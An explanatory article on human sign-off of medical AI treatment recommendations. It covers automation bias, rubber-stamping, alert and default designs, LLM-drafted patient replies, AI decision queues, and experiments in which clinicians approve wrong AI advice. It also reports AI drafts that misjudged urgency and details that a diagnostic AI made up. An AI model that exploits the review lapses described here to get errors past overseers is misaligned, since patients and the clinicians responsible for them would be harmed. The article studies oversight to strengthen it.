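# Human approval of AI treatment recommendations: how clinicians and patients sign off, and where the check fails

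## The two approvals: what clinicians and patients sign off, and why

Medical AI systems increasingly propose treatments, such as a drug, a dose, or a change to a care plan. In most settings, a proposal is carried out only after a clinician, usually a doctor, signs the order and the patient agrees to the treatment. *Sign-off* is the recorded act by which a clinician approves a recommendation so that someone can carry it out. *Informed consent* is the patient's voluntary agreement to a treatment after hearing what matters to the decision. These AI systems are a type of *clinical decision support*, which covers any program that gives a clinician or patient information or recommendations about a particular patient's care.

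The designers of early programs imagined that computers would eventually take over the clinician's decisions. *Artificial intelligence-based clinical decision support in modern medical physics* describes a more modest aim today. Clinician and software together should decide better than either would alone, and the clinician should overrule any advice that looks inappropriate. This works only if the clinician can tell good advice from bad and makes the effort to do so.

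### One prescription, from software to patient

In a hypothetical case, a 63-year-old woman has had blood pressure readings around 160/95 at three visits in a row. Her clinic's software processes her electronic record, which contains the readings, a kidney test from last year, and a medication list that includes amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug. The software recommends adding a second drug, lisinopril, which is sensible given the record. But her blood pressure is high because she is taking nothing for it. She stopped taking amlodipine in April because it made her ankles swell, and nobody recorded that.

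Her doctor can reject the recommendation, change the drug or the dose, or ask for a new kidney test first. He has all the information the software had, and he could settle the matter by asking her one question about the amlodipine. Nothing about the recommendation looks odd, so whether he asks depends on how much time he has.

The patient can refuse, ask for time to think, or agree and then never collect the prescription. She alone knows for certain which tablets she takes. What she may not know is that this matters. If the doctor tells her that her pressure is still too high and that a second tablet should help, she could easily assume that he already knows about her ankles. (In a real clinic this conversation often comes before the doctor's signature, or runs alongside it.)

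The pharmacy's computer shows which medicines the patient has collected and when. A pharmacist who notices that she last picked up amlodipine in March can hold the new prescription and phone the clinic. But the pharmacist probably can't see her blood pressure readings and may have no way to tell that software suggested the prescription. Once she has the tablets at home, she can stop taking them at any time, and she will be the first to notice a side effect.

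At least three people can stop this order, but they give less protection if they all miss the same errors. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them misses half of all bad orders. If they miss them independently, one bad order in eight gets through. If all three trust the same out-of-date medication list, and so miss the same half, one in two gets through and the later checks add nothing. The pharmacist's refill dates and the patient's own knowledge are valuable because they don't come from that list.

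### What each approval is for

The doctor's signature certifies that the treatment is medically sound. It should mean that the diagnosis is right, the drug and dose suit the patient, nothing else she takes makes the drug dangerous, and no clearly better option has been overlooked. The patient's agreement means that she is willing to have the treatment. She isn't expected to check the pharmacology, but she is the authority on whether the treatment is worth swollen ankles or a daily tablet, and she is entitled to refuse it even if it is medically sound. The law sets what the doctor must tell her before she decides.

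People defend the approval step on three grounds: it catches errors, respects the patient's choice, and makes someone responsible. Evidence that approval does one of these is weak evidence that it does the others. Researchers can test error-catching by giving reviewers a mix of good and bad recommendations, then counting how many bad ones they stop and how many good ones they reject. Respect for choice can't be scored this way, because a patient who turns down the "right" answer may have chosen well.

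Unlike the other reasons for sign-off, assigning responsibility doesn't require anyone to check anything. A doctor who approves the lisinopril without reading the recommendation has caught no errors, but his name is still on the order. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, contrasts unassisted decisions, for which an identified licensed clinician is accountable, with algorithmic decision support, where accountability is spread across the developers, the organisations that deploy the system and the people who use it. Sign-off makes one person accountable again.

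Whether this is fair depends on how much of the decision that person really makes. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions the usual view that AI systems advise and professionals decide. It gives the example of a junior doctor in a busy emergency department treating a patient with chest pain. She formally makes the decision, but she is short of time, and her department's guideline is to consult the new AI system.

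### From rules to language models

Computers have been recommending treatments for about half a century. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the early 1970s, identified the bacteria likely to be causing a severe infection and recommended an antibiotic and a dose based on the patient's weight. It was an expert system, meaning its builders wrote specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. The program worked backwards through those rules, from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. Other early systems included a program in Leeds that helped diagnose abdominal pain, and HELP, which issued alerts.

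Clinical decision support systems began as research projects and became part of ordinary care as hospitals adopted electronic records and computerized order entry, in which doctors type prescriptions into a system that can check each order immediately. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020) write in *An overview of clinical decision support systems* that clinicians now usually receive decision support through electronic records.

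*Three epochs of artificial intelligence in health care* (Howell, Corrado and DeSalvo, 2024) divides the field's history by how the systems work: first hand-written rules and probabilistic models, then deep learning, then generative AI. For someone who has to approve a recommendation, a slightly different division, based on what appears on the screen, is more useful.

Rule-based alerts fire when an order meets a condition that someone has written down, such as a drug interaction. They remain the most common form of decision support, according to *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* (2025), and the US government requires decision support in the record systems it certifies. The same paper describes the alerts as often unspecific and badly timed, and says they miss much of the clinical context. Still, a doctor who doubts an alert can in principle look up the rule.

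Predictive models learn patterns from past patients' data and typically produce a number, such as a 14% risk of stroke within ten years. They have no written rule to look up. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) notes that the quality of an expert system depends on its experts, while that of a learned model depends on its training data, which the doctor at the bedside can't inspect.

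Large language models (LLMs), which reached the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, are AI systems that learn from text and produce written answers. An LLM can read all of a patient's notes, recommend lisinopril, explain its reasons in a paragraph and answer follow-up questions. This is much closer to a colleague's advice than an alert is, and may be harder to judge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call the abilities of general-purpose AI systems "jagged", because a system that does well on hard problems can still fail on some that look easier. A doctor who has seen an LLM handle difficult cases therefore can't safely assume that it will get simple ones right. Sánchez suggests that fluent text might itself make clinicians less critical, but calls this a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly.

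### Automation bias

The worry that people stop checking machines predates LLM tools and came out of aviation, where autopilots and warning systems prevented some accidents and contributed to others. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They take a mental shortcut (a heuristic) by accepting the machine's output as the answer instead of searching for information themselves.

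The bias leads to two types of error. An *error of commission* is acting on automated advice that is wrong. The doctor commits one when he adds lisinopril to a drug that his patient isn't taking. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, gives a more dangerous example: a doctor follows a model's advice and starts HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection, a serious fungal disease. An *error of omission* is missing something because the system did not flag it. Lisinopril can raise potassium, so the doctor would commit this error if the woman's last blood test had shown high potassium and he went ahead because no warning appeared. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) studied both types of error.

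Reading a recommendation carefully before signing off helps mainly with errors of commission. To catch errors of omission, the doctor has to check things the software never mentioned, which is most of the work the software was supposed to save.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, applied evidence from aviation and other fields to clinical software. They searched 13,821 papers and kept 74. Trust in the system, low confidence in one's own judgement, heavy workload, complex tasks and shortage of time all made over-reliance more likely. The doctoral thesis that grew around the review, Goddard (2012), *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, reports a pooled comparison of four controlled studies. Clinicians made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with erroneous automated support, and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The pooled estimate was a 26% higher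 risk of a wrong decision with erroneous support (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

A comparison between groups can't show who changed their mind, so Goddard turned to four other studies that recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a system. In 6% to 11% of cases, a clinician switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In one of these studies, correct answers still rose from 29% to 50% with the system, even though clinicians switched from right to wrong in 7% of cases. These studies concerned diagnoses and clinical questions, so they show how reviewers behave but don't measure errors in treatment orders. Goddard also points out that very few of the studies reported how often the software was right. A low rate of switching to wrong answers could therefore mean that clinicians resisted bad advice, or just that they saw little of it.

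Decision support may still be worthwhile on balance. A *BMJ* meta-analysis of 108 trials (Kwan et al., 2020) found that it raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. But "recommended" here means recommended by the software, so the figure measures agreement with the software and can't show when clinicians should have disagreed.

### Why attention lapses

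The most influential explanation is about attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on *complacency*, the failure to monitor a machine closely enough. Researchers had mostly treated these as separate problems, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that they overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when a person has several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People focus on the work that won't get done without them and pay less attention to the machine because it usually works, so they aren't watching it properly when it fails.

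On this account, a lapse doesn't require laziness or ignorance, and experts and teams are susceptible as well as novices and individuals. The account also implies that a more reliable system can make the person checking it less effective. Suppose a doctor reviews 30 recommendations a day. If one in a hundred is wrong, she sees a bad one roughly every three working days. If one in a thousand is wrong, she sees one about every seven weeks, and all the checks in between turn out to be unnecessary. Patients are much better off with the second system, but the doctor is probably worse at catching its remaining errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) similarly describes the worst conditions for catching an error as a generally reliable system, several concurrent tasks and the end of a shift.

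The clinician's job has also changed. In *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?*, David Lyell, who studies decision support at Macquarie University, told The Medical Republic that clinicians who use such tools are "supervising a machine that's performing the task". Supervising and prescribing are different skills, and a doctor can be good at only one of them.

*Rubber-stamping* means approving recommendations as a formality, without examining them. People often confuse it with automation bias, a related failure in which a doctor may sincerely believe that she has checked. A doctor who rubber-stamps knows that he hasn't, perhaps because he has forty approvals waiting and no time for them. The signatures look identical in the record, but more time might fix rubber-stamping and do much less for automation bias.

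Researchers disagree about whether training reduces automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Goddard and colleagues list training among the things that may reduce it, though the thesis reports mixed evidence, with some sign of fewer commission errors after training but no effect in another study. These positions are not far apart, since training could reduce errors without coming close to eliminating them.

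Requiring a clinician's signature assigns responsibility, and one hope is that it also helps to catch errors, because people may check a decision more carefully when they have to answer for it. The evidence for this is mixed. Goddard found two studies in which experimenters made people more accountable and vigilance improved. In another study, a similar attempt to increase accountability had no effect, but participants who already felt accountable made fewer errors. A required signature imposes accountability from outside, and it may do little for a clinician who has come to regard the decision as the machine's.

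## How software puts a treatment recommendation up for approval

The recommendation to add lisinopril could reach the woman's doctor in several ways. It might block his screen until he responds, wait in a sidebar, or arrive as an order that is already filled in. A language model could draft a message about the new tablet for the doctor to send her, or prepare the whole case and hold it in a queue until he has looked at it. Some systems act first and show a doctor afterwards. These designs differ in how much work it takes to approve or reject the same advice, and in what happens to the patient if the doctor does nothing.

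### Alerts that interrupt

An interrupting alert covers the screen until the clinician responds. The mildest kind closes with one click. A *hard stop* stays open until the clinician picks one of the permitted responses.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined a hard-stop alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure at 15 primary care clinics. The alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart. It showed why it had fired, the relevant readings, links to guidelines, and a set of orders with the boxes already ticked. For a patient taking neither lisinopril nor a similar drug, these orders were 5 mg of lisinopril and a blood test. The doctor had to choose a reason from a list to override the alert, but could postpone it to the next visit without giving a reason.

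Clicking "accept" moved the orders to a basket, where the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors signed only about a third of those orders, and Samal and colleagues think doctors changed their minds about most of the rest. But the alert probably influenced more prescriptions than the clicks on its buttons show, because doctors who saw it placed orders in line with its advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% for doctors who didn't see it.

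Doctors later cancelled eight of the drug orders as errors that the second step had missed, four of them after the patient pointed out the mistake. One patient had noticed losartan, a drug they had never taken, on a visit summary. The doctor concluded that the order was probably a misunderstanding.

Alerts also make it easy to dismiss good advice by reflex. Doctors override most alerts of this kind, and one clinician in a usability study said, "I just barely breeze right through it and just hit dismiss". Alerts can also come too early. A doctor in the kidney disease trial complained of having to respond before meeting the patient.

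A hard stop makes dismissal harder. Karalis, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Health Record Alerts to Improve Lipid Lowering*, compared two periods at a Philadelphia cardiology practice, one with a cholesterol alert that doctors could dismiss and a later one with a hard stop. During the hard-stop period, use of the add-on drug ezetimibe rose from 12% to 35% of patients, whereas few patients received it in the earlier period. The share of patients who reached their cholesterol target did not differ significantly. It's hard to credit the hard stop alone with the extra prescribing, since the cardiologists also had to attend a webinar when it began. (One of the study's authors works for Amgen, which sells another of the recommended drugs.)

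A hard stop blocks work on a patient's record until someone responds, which can be dangerous. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review, includes a randomized trial of a near hard stop. Investigators ended the trial early after the alert delayed treatment that four patients needed.

### Suggestions that wait to be noticed

A passive suggestion appears as a flag, a line in a sidebar or an item at the top of a list. One click usually opens the details. If nobody clicks, nothing happens, and there may be no way to tell whether the clinician disagreed with the advice or never saw it.

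Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019), in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, showed 12 hospital clinicians advice to start lisinopril in a patient with heart failure, once as a pop-up and once in a sidebar, in random order. Seven of the 12 didn't quickly notice the sidebar and had to be shown where it was, including four who had already seen the pop-up. In this small laboratory test, the clinicians found the pop-up hard to miss but annoying, while the sidebar didn't interrupt them but was easy to overlook. Some senior residents preferred the sidebar because they went through every patient's checklist at the end of the day anyway.

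Suggestions that don't interrupt clinicians can also do better in a pilot than in a full trial. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes six tools meant to discourage overtreatment of older adults with diabetes. A pilot at two clinics improved adherence to the guideline by about 5 percentage points, but the full randomized trial found no effect. The trial in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* tests more directly what interruption adds. Its protocol divides 181 primary care practices into three groups, which get a passive flag for patients at high risk of an opioid overdose, the same flag plus interrupting alerts, or neither. Software can also combine the two forms. The AI Consult tool in Kenya, for example, interrupts only for its most serious warnings.

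### Pre-filled orders and defaults

A *default* is the option that takes effect unless someone changes it. In an electronic prescription, it may be the drug, the dose or the number of tablets. The doctor sees a completed form and signs all of it with one click. Nothing is ordered until the doctor signs, but a doctor who signs without checking the tablet count prescribes the default number.

Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly the default quantity affects prescribing in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*. They randomized 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments in the Bronx, with 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients starting an opioid painkiller. New prescriptions opened with 10 tablets filled in at half the sites, while at the rest the number was typically 30 or blank. Prescribers at all sites could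 freely change the number.

At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%. It also rose at the other sites, from 28.4% to 36.0%, because opioid prescribing was falling anyway. After adjustment, the default accounted for a rise of 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 9.2) and a reduction of about two tablets per prescription. Repeat prescriptions didn't increase significantly overall. In an exploratory analysis, which is weaker evidence than the main one, repeat prescriptions and emergency visits did increase for the more tightly controlled opioids relative to the others, so 10 tablets may have been too few for some of those patients.

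Other defaults have had much larger effects. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, describes a hospital that wanted doctors to order a platelet count after a blood transfusion. They did so for 7% of patients before the count became a default and 59.4% afterwards. When the researchers switched the default off again, the rate fell to 7.5%. The reversal makes some other change at the hospital an unlikely explanation, and it suggests that the doctors had mostly left the default unchanged rather than become convinced that the test was useful.

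*Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* helps explain why, through interviews with 16 ear, nose and throat surgeons whose record system had cut its default from 30 opioid doses to 12. None knew about the change, but ten had written at least one prescription for 12 doses, and some of those ten were sure they hadn't. Some surgeons said that accepting the default was less work than changing it. Others assumed that whoever set the number had a good reason.

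Both explanations apply even when the default is wrong. If software fills in a wrong dose, the doctor is more likely to sign it because accepting it saves effort and the dose seems to be endorsed.

A stronger default goes ahead without a signature. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested one at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee with 562 patients who had advanced cancer. Each week, software scored patients' records to find people who might benefit from palliative care, which treats the symptoms and distress of serious illness. Research staff checked each case, and then the patient's clinician received a message that a referral would follow. Clinicians had 48 hours to object and give a reason. If they didn't, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a visit.

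In the clinics with this system, 44% of patients completed a palliative care visit within 12 weeks, compared with 8% in the other clinics. Among patients who died during the trial, 6.5% in the clinics with the system had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% in the others. Quality-of-life scores didn't improve measurably, though many patients never completed the surveys.

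Clinicians stopped 31 of the 296 referrals. Of the 265 patients whose referrals went ahead, 99 did not agree to a visit, so patients stopped about three times as many referrals as clinicians did. These figures don't show how many of the clinicians who didn't respond agreed with the referral and how many never opened the message. This may not matter much for an offer that the patient can decline over the phone, but it would matter a great deal if the default were a new drug and the patient assumed that her doctor had chosen it.

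### Drafts that the clinician edits and sends

Many health systems now use LLMs to draft replies to patients' messages in online portals. The clinician sees the patient's question and a complete draft answer, and can send the answer with one click. If nobody acts, the patient gets no reply. The replies often contain treatment advice, such as whether to stop taking a tablet or go to hospital tonight, even though they look like correspondence.

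*The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) tested drafts by GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old. Six cancer specialists answered simulated patient messages themselves, then edited GPT-4's drafts. They rated the drafts 156 times, with two doctors rating some of the drafts. In 11 ratings (7.1%), the specialist saw a risk of severe harm if the draft went out unedited, and in one a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it.

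The edited replies were closer to the AI's drafts than to the specialists' own answers, in both length and content. On average, the specialists wrote 34 words when they started from scratch, while the drafts ran to 169 words and the edited versions to 160. With the drafts, agreement between doctors rose from 0.10 to 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That could be an improvement, if the drafts pulled doctors towards better answers. But it also means that doctors were adopting the model's recommendations when they were supposed to be using it to express their own. Some systems are designed to prevent this by making doctors decide before they see the AI's answer.

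Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice errors in AI drafts by giving 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a missed warning of a possible blood clot, and the attribution of a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when the child had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

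Only one of the 20 doctors caught all four errors. Each error got past at least 13 of them, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, reports that doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. In the survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

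These figures also show that editing a draft is poor evidence that a doctor checked it. For each faulty draft, at least 13 doctors missed the error, but no more than nine sent the draft unedited. So at least four doctors changed something else in each message and left the dangerous part in. A hospital that monitored its doctors by counting edits would have recorded these doctors as careful reviewers. Biro and colleagues didn't have a group answer the messages without AI, so their study can't show how many doctors would have missed the blood clot unaided.

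In daily practice, clinicians ignore many drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a hospital outside the English-speaking world where clinicians used the draft as a starting point for 58% of messages. They wrote faster when they did, but they spent longer reading before they acted, and their total time in the inbox stayed about the same. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found low use, edits to almost every draft, and inconsistent time savings across live pilots.

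Better drafts may not save doctors time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed only 8.3% of the text, but they saved no review time because they still had to verify everything. Worse drafts can take more time than they save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, from which researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. If careful checking takes about as long as writing, a draft saves time mainly when the doctor checks less carefully.

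### Queues of AI decisions awaiting a doctor

In a queue, the AI does most of the consultation and the doctor reviews the finished case later. K Health, an American online clinic, has a chatbot interview patients and suggest treatments, but issues no prescription until a doctor has reviewed the case. Google researchers ran the most detailed test of this design, building a version of their medical chatbot AMIE that had to leave the final decision to a doctor.

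In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had AMIE, a conversational diagnostic AI, interview actors playing patients in 60 written cases. AMIE could ask about symptoms and history, but it had to withhold any diagnosis and any recommendation about tests, drugs or other treatment for that person. A second AI agent screened every reply before the patient saw it and rewrote any that broke this rule. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities yet. An independent rater found no medical advice in 90% of AMIE's consultations and no clear breach in the rest.

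The reviewing doctor then opened a screen with the full transcript on the left, a structured note with AMIE's diagnosis and plan in the middle, and a draft message to the patient on the right. The doctor could edit the note and the message, then click once to either send the message or request a follow-up consultation instead. Until the doctor chose, the patient received neither a diagnosis nor a plan.

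For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same rule. The 20 experienced doctors who reviewed the cases didn't know which came from AMIE. They spent about 40% less time on an AMIE case than a doctor needs for a full consultation by text, although the consultation times come from an earlier study. They took slightly longer to review AMIE's cases than the clinicians', probably because AMIE wrote longer notes.

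AMIE did better work than either group. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, against 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the others. The reviewers approved its message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. But a separate panel of doctors rated only half of the reviewers' decisions on AMIE's cases as appropriate, and 40% and 28% of those on the two human groups' cases. The panel usually objected to how the reviewer had edited the note.

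The panel rated AMIE's diagnoses as better after the reviewers' edits in four of the 60 cases and worse in 13. This result calls for caution because, as Vedadi and colleagues point out, some reviewers were editing with billing or other readers in mind, and the panel may have judged long AI notes by different standards. The reviewers also consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up. The 93% approval rate could reflect a good AI or lax reviewers, and the study can't distinguish between the two because it included no deliberately bad plans for the reviewers to find.

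The reviewers complained that they couldn't easily contact patients. That would matter in the lisinopril case, where the doctor needs to ask one question about amlodipine. If the AI hasn't already asked it, a doctor working through a queue can get the answer only by sending the case back for another consultation, which takes far more effort than signing.

### Review after the action

A doctor can also supervise an AI while it talks freely to patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), an AI called AMIE interviewed real patients at a primary care clinic and told them about possible diagnoses itself, while a human watched in real time. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. This result is encouraging, but the study was small and concerned diagnoses rather than treatments, and this kind of supervision requires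 a person to sit through every conversation.

Mo, a chatbot run by the French health company Alan, has looser timing for review. Vedadi and colleagues describe a system in which a doctor must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. Afterwards, the doctor reads the whole transcript and writes the patient a summary. Supervising doctors have long done a slower version of this when they audit charts or prescriptions that a nurse practitioner has already handled.

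Here a click confirms something that has already happened, and the AI's advice stands if nobody reviews the case. A reviewer can easily find an error too late, and how much that matters depends on the treatment. If an AI had prescribed the lisinopril, a doctor who read the case the next morning could phone the patient, ask about the amlodipine and cancel the prescription with little harm done. The same delay could be fatal if the AI had prescribed penicillin to someone severely allergic to it. Utah's prescribing pilots move towards this kind of review in stages.

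The table compares the designs in their usual forms.

| Design | Effort to approve | Effort to reject | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting alert | One click, often followed by a signature | One click, plus a reason if it is a hard stop | No order; a hard stop also blocks further work |
| Passive suggestion | Notice it, open it and place the order | None | No order |
| Pre-filled order | One signature | Notice the default and change it | No order, but unchanged defaults take effect on signing |
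| Opt-out order | None | Reply before the deadline, sometimes with a reason | The order goes ahead |
| Draft reply | One click | Rewrite the message or start again | The patient gets no answer |
| Queue of AI decisions | Read the case and sign | Edit the plan or arrange another consultation | The patient waits for a diagnosis and plan |
| Review after the action | One click at most | Contact the patient and reverse the treatment | The AI's decision stands |

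## How often clinicians accept wrong recommendations in experiments

Alerts, drafts, queues and defaults all depend on a reviewer who can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Rejecting a correct recommendation causes harm, so review protects patients only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

### The arithmetic of a sign-off

Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of its recommendations wrong. The reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects a share *f* of the right ones. If she puts every caught error right, and every mistaken rejection harms the patient, the final error rate is

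*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the wrong recommendations she approves. The second is the right ones she turns into errors.

Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 AI recommendations, 8% of them wrong, and she catches 40% of the errors and rejects 3% of the good advice. She stops 32 of the 80 wrong recommendations and approves 48, but she also rejects about 28 of the 920 right ones. Patients suffer about 76 errors, compared with 80 if she had approved everything.

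Now suppose the developers improve the system until it is wrong only 1% of the time, or 10 times in 1,000 recommendations. The same doctor still rejects 3% of the good advice, about 30 of the 990 correct recommendations, so her review does more harm than good even if she catches all ten errors. The table gives the results for four imaginary reviewers, per 1,000 recommendations.

| Reviewer | Errors left, AI wrong 8% of the time | Agreement rate | Errors left, AI wrong 1% of the time | Agreement rate |
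|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| Catches 40% of errors, rejects 3% of good advice | 76 | 94% | 36 | 97% |
| Catches all errors, rejects 3% of good advice | 28 | 89% | 30 | 96% |
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 92% | 0 | 99% |

The *agreement rate*, the share of recommendations that the reviewer approves, is easy to collect but nearly useless on its own. If an AI is wrong 8% of the time, a perfect reviewer has an agreement rate of 92%, a mediocre one 94%, and one who approves everything without reading it 100%.

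Review reduces errors only when *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the share of AI recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of those that the doctor catches, and *f* is the share of good recommendations that the doctor rejects. For a doctor who catches 40% of errors and rejects 3% of good advice, review helps only when the AI is wrong more than about 7% of the time.

Not every mistaken rejection does harm. A doctor who wrongly rejects lisinopril may prescribe another drug that works just as well. If only one mistaken rejection in ten harms anyone, the doctor reviewing the better system prevents four errors and causes three, so her review is barely worthwhile. Errors also differ in severity, and catching one fatal overdose would justify many needless rejections. But a high catch rate means little unless we also know how often the AI is wrong and how much good advice the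 reviewer rejects.

### Who changed their mind

An approval doesn't show whether the doctor followed the AI or already agreed with it. To tell which, researchers need the doctor's answers from before and after the advice, as in the four studies Goddard used. Two measures are based on these answers.

*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often clinicians switched to the AI's answer when they were first wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. A clinician who always switches scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and one who never switches scores 0% and 100%.

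*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports the data needed to estimate these measures. Clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images of the ear, before and after seeing the AI's answer. They first disagreed with the AI in 499 cases and switched to its answer in 395 of them, and 379 of those switches produced a correct diagnosis. The published counts imply that clinicians who were first wrong accepted the AI's correct answer at least 84% of the time (RAIR), while those who were first right kept their answer against the AI's wrong one about 70% of the time (RSR).

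In 13 cases, a clinician who was right disagreed with the AI and ended up wrong. That is 1% of all the diagnoses in the study, but about 30% of the cases in which a clinician needed to hold out against the AI. Either figure could appear in a headline. (In another 33 cases, clinicians abandoned a right answer that the AI had agreed with. Neither RAIR nor RSR counts these.)

Published results differ in large part because experiments count different things. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a 7% rate of automation bias among 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples. This rate counts the times an expert abandoned a right answer after wrong advice from the AI. Other experiments count every wrong recommendation that a clinician approved, including in cases the clinician would have got wrong alone, and report rates of 50% or 60%.

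### Experiments on treatment decisions

Jacobs and colleagues (2021) studied how machine-learning recommendations affect clinicians' choice of antidepressant. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) cites that study among the evidence that people correct too few of an AI's mistakes. Its two experiments tested whether doctors would do better if they could see for themselves that the AI was wrong.

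In the first experiment, 105 doctors recruited online each saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome. The doctors read that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug still in development and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

Patients recovered at the same rates whatever their label, 70% with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both.

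One reason the doctors didn't find out may be that acting on the labels made them look accurate. At these treatment rates, the average doctor would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only 14 of the other 30. The whole gap arose because doctors withheld the drug more often from the second group. To notice this, a doctor had to compare the two groups using only patients who had received the drug.

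In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups, when the correct rating was zero. Doctors who gave the drug more often tended to think it worked better. An average doctor treated about 23 of the "highly sensitive" patients and saw 16 recover. About five of the seven untreated patients recovered too, but a doctor who overlooked them could find the 16 recoveries impressive.

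The doctors in the first experiment also reported how reliable they thought the AI was and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer predicted how often they gave the drug.

The doctors had reasonable grounds for following the labels. They knew nothing about the disease, and in real work they often have to trust a classification that somebody else has validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels might have been sensible, but argue that the doctors' ratings of the drug should still have reflected the recoveries they saw. That seems right, since a doctor can follow a protocol and still notice that it isn't working. The second experiment is weaker evidence that the AI caused the belief in a useless drug, because people often overrate ineffective treatments when most patients recover anyway, and no group of doctors worked without labels. The labels did clearly cause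 the difference between the two groups of patients.

A simpler test is to show clinicians right and wrong recommendations and count how many of each they approve. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) did this with 59 nurses and nine doctors in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. The vignettes were written cases, so no real patient was at risk. Each participant read 21 of them, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and accepted or rejected the advice. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong.

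Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). The 112 rejections include 26 cases in which time ran out before they chose. Participants made these errors even though they saw after every case whether the AI had been right, and gained or lost points.

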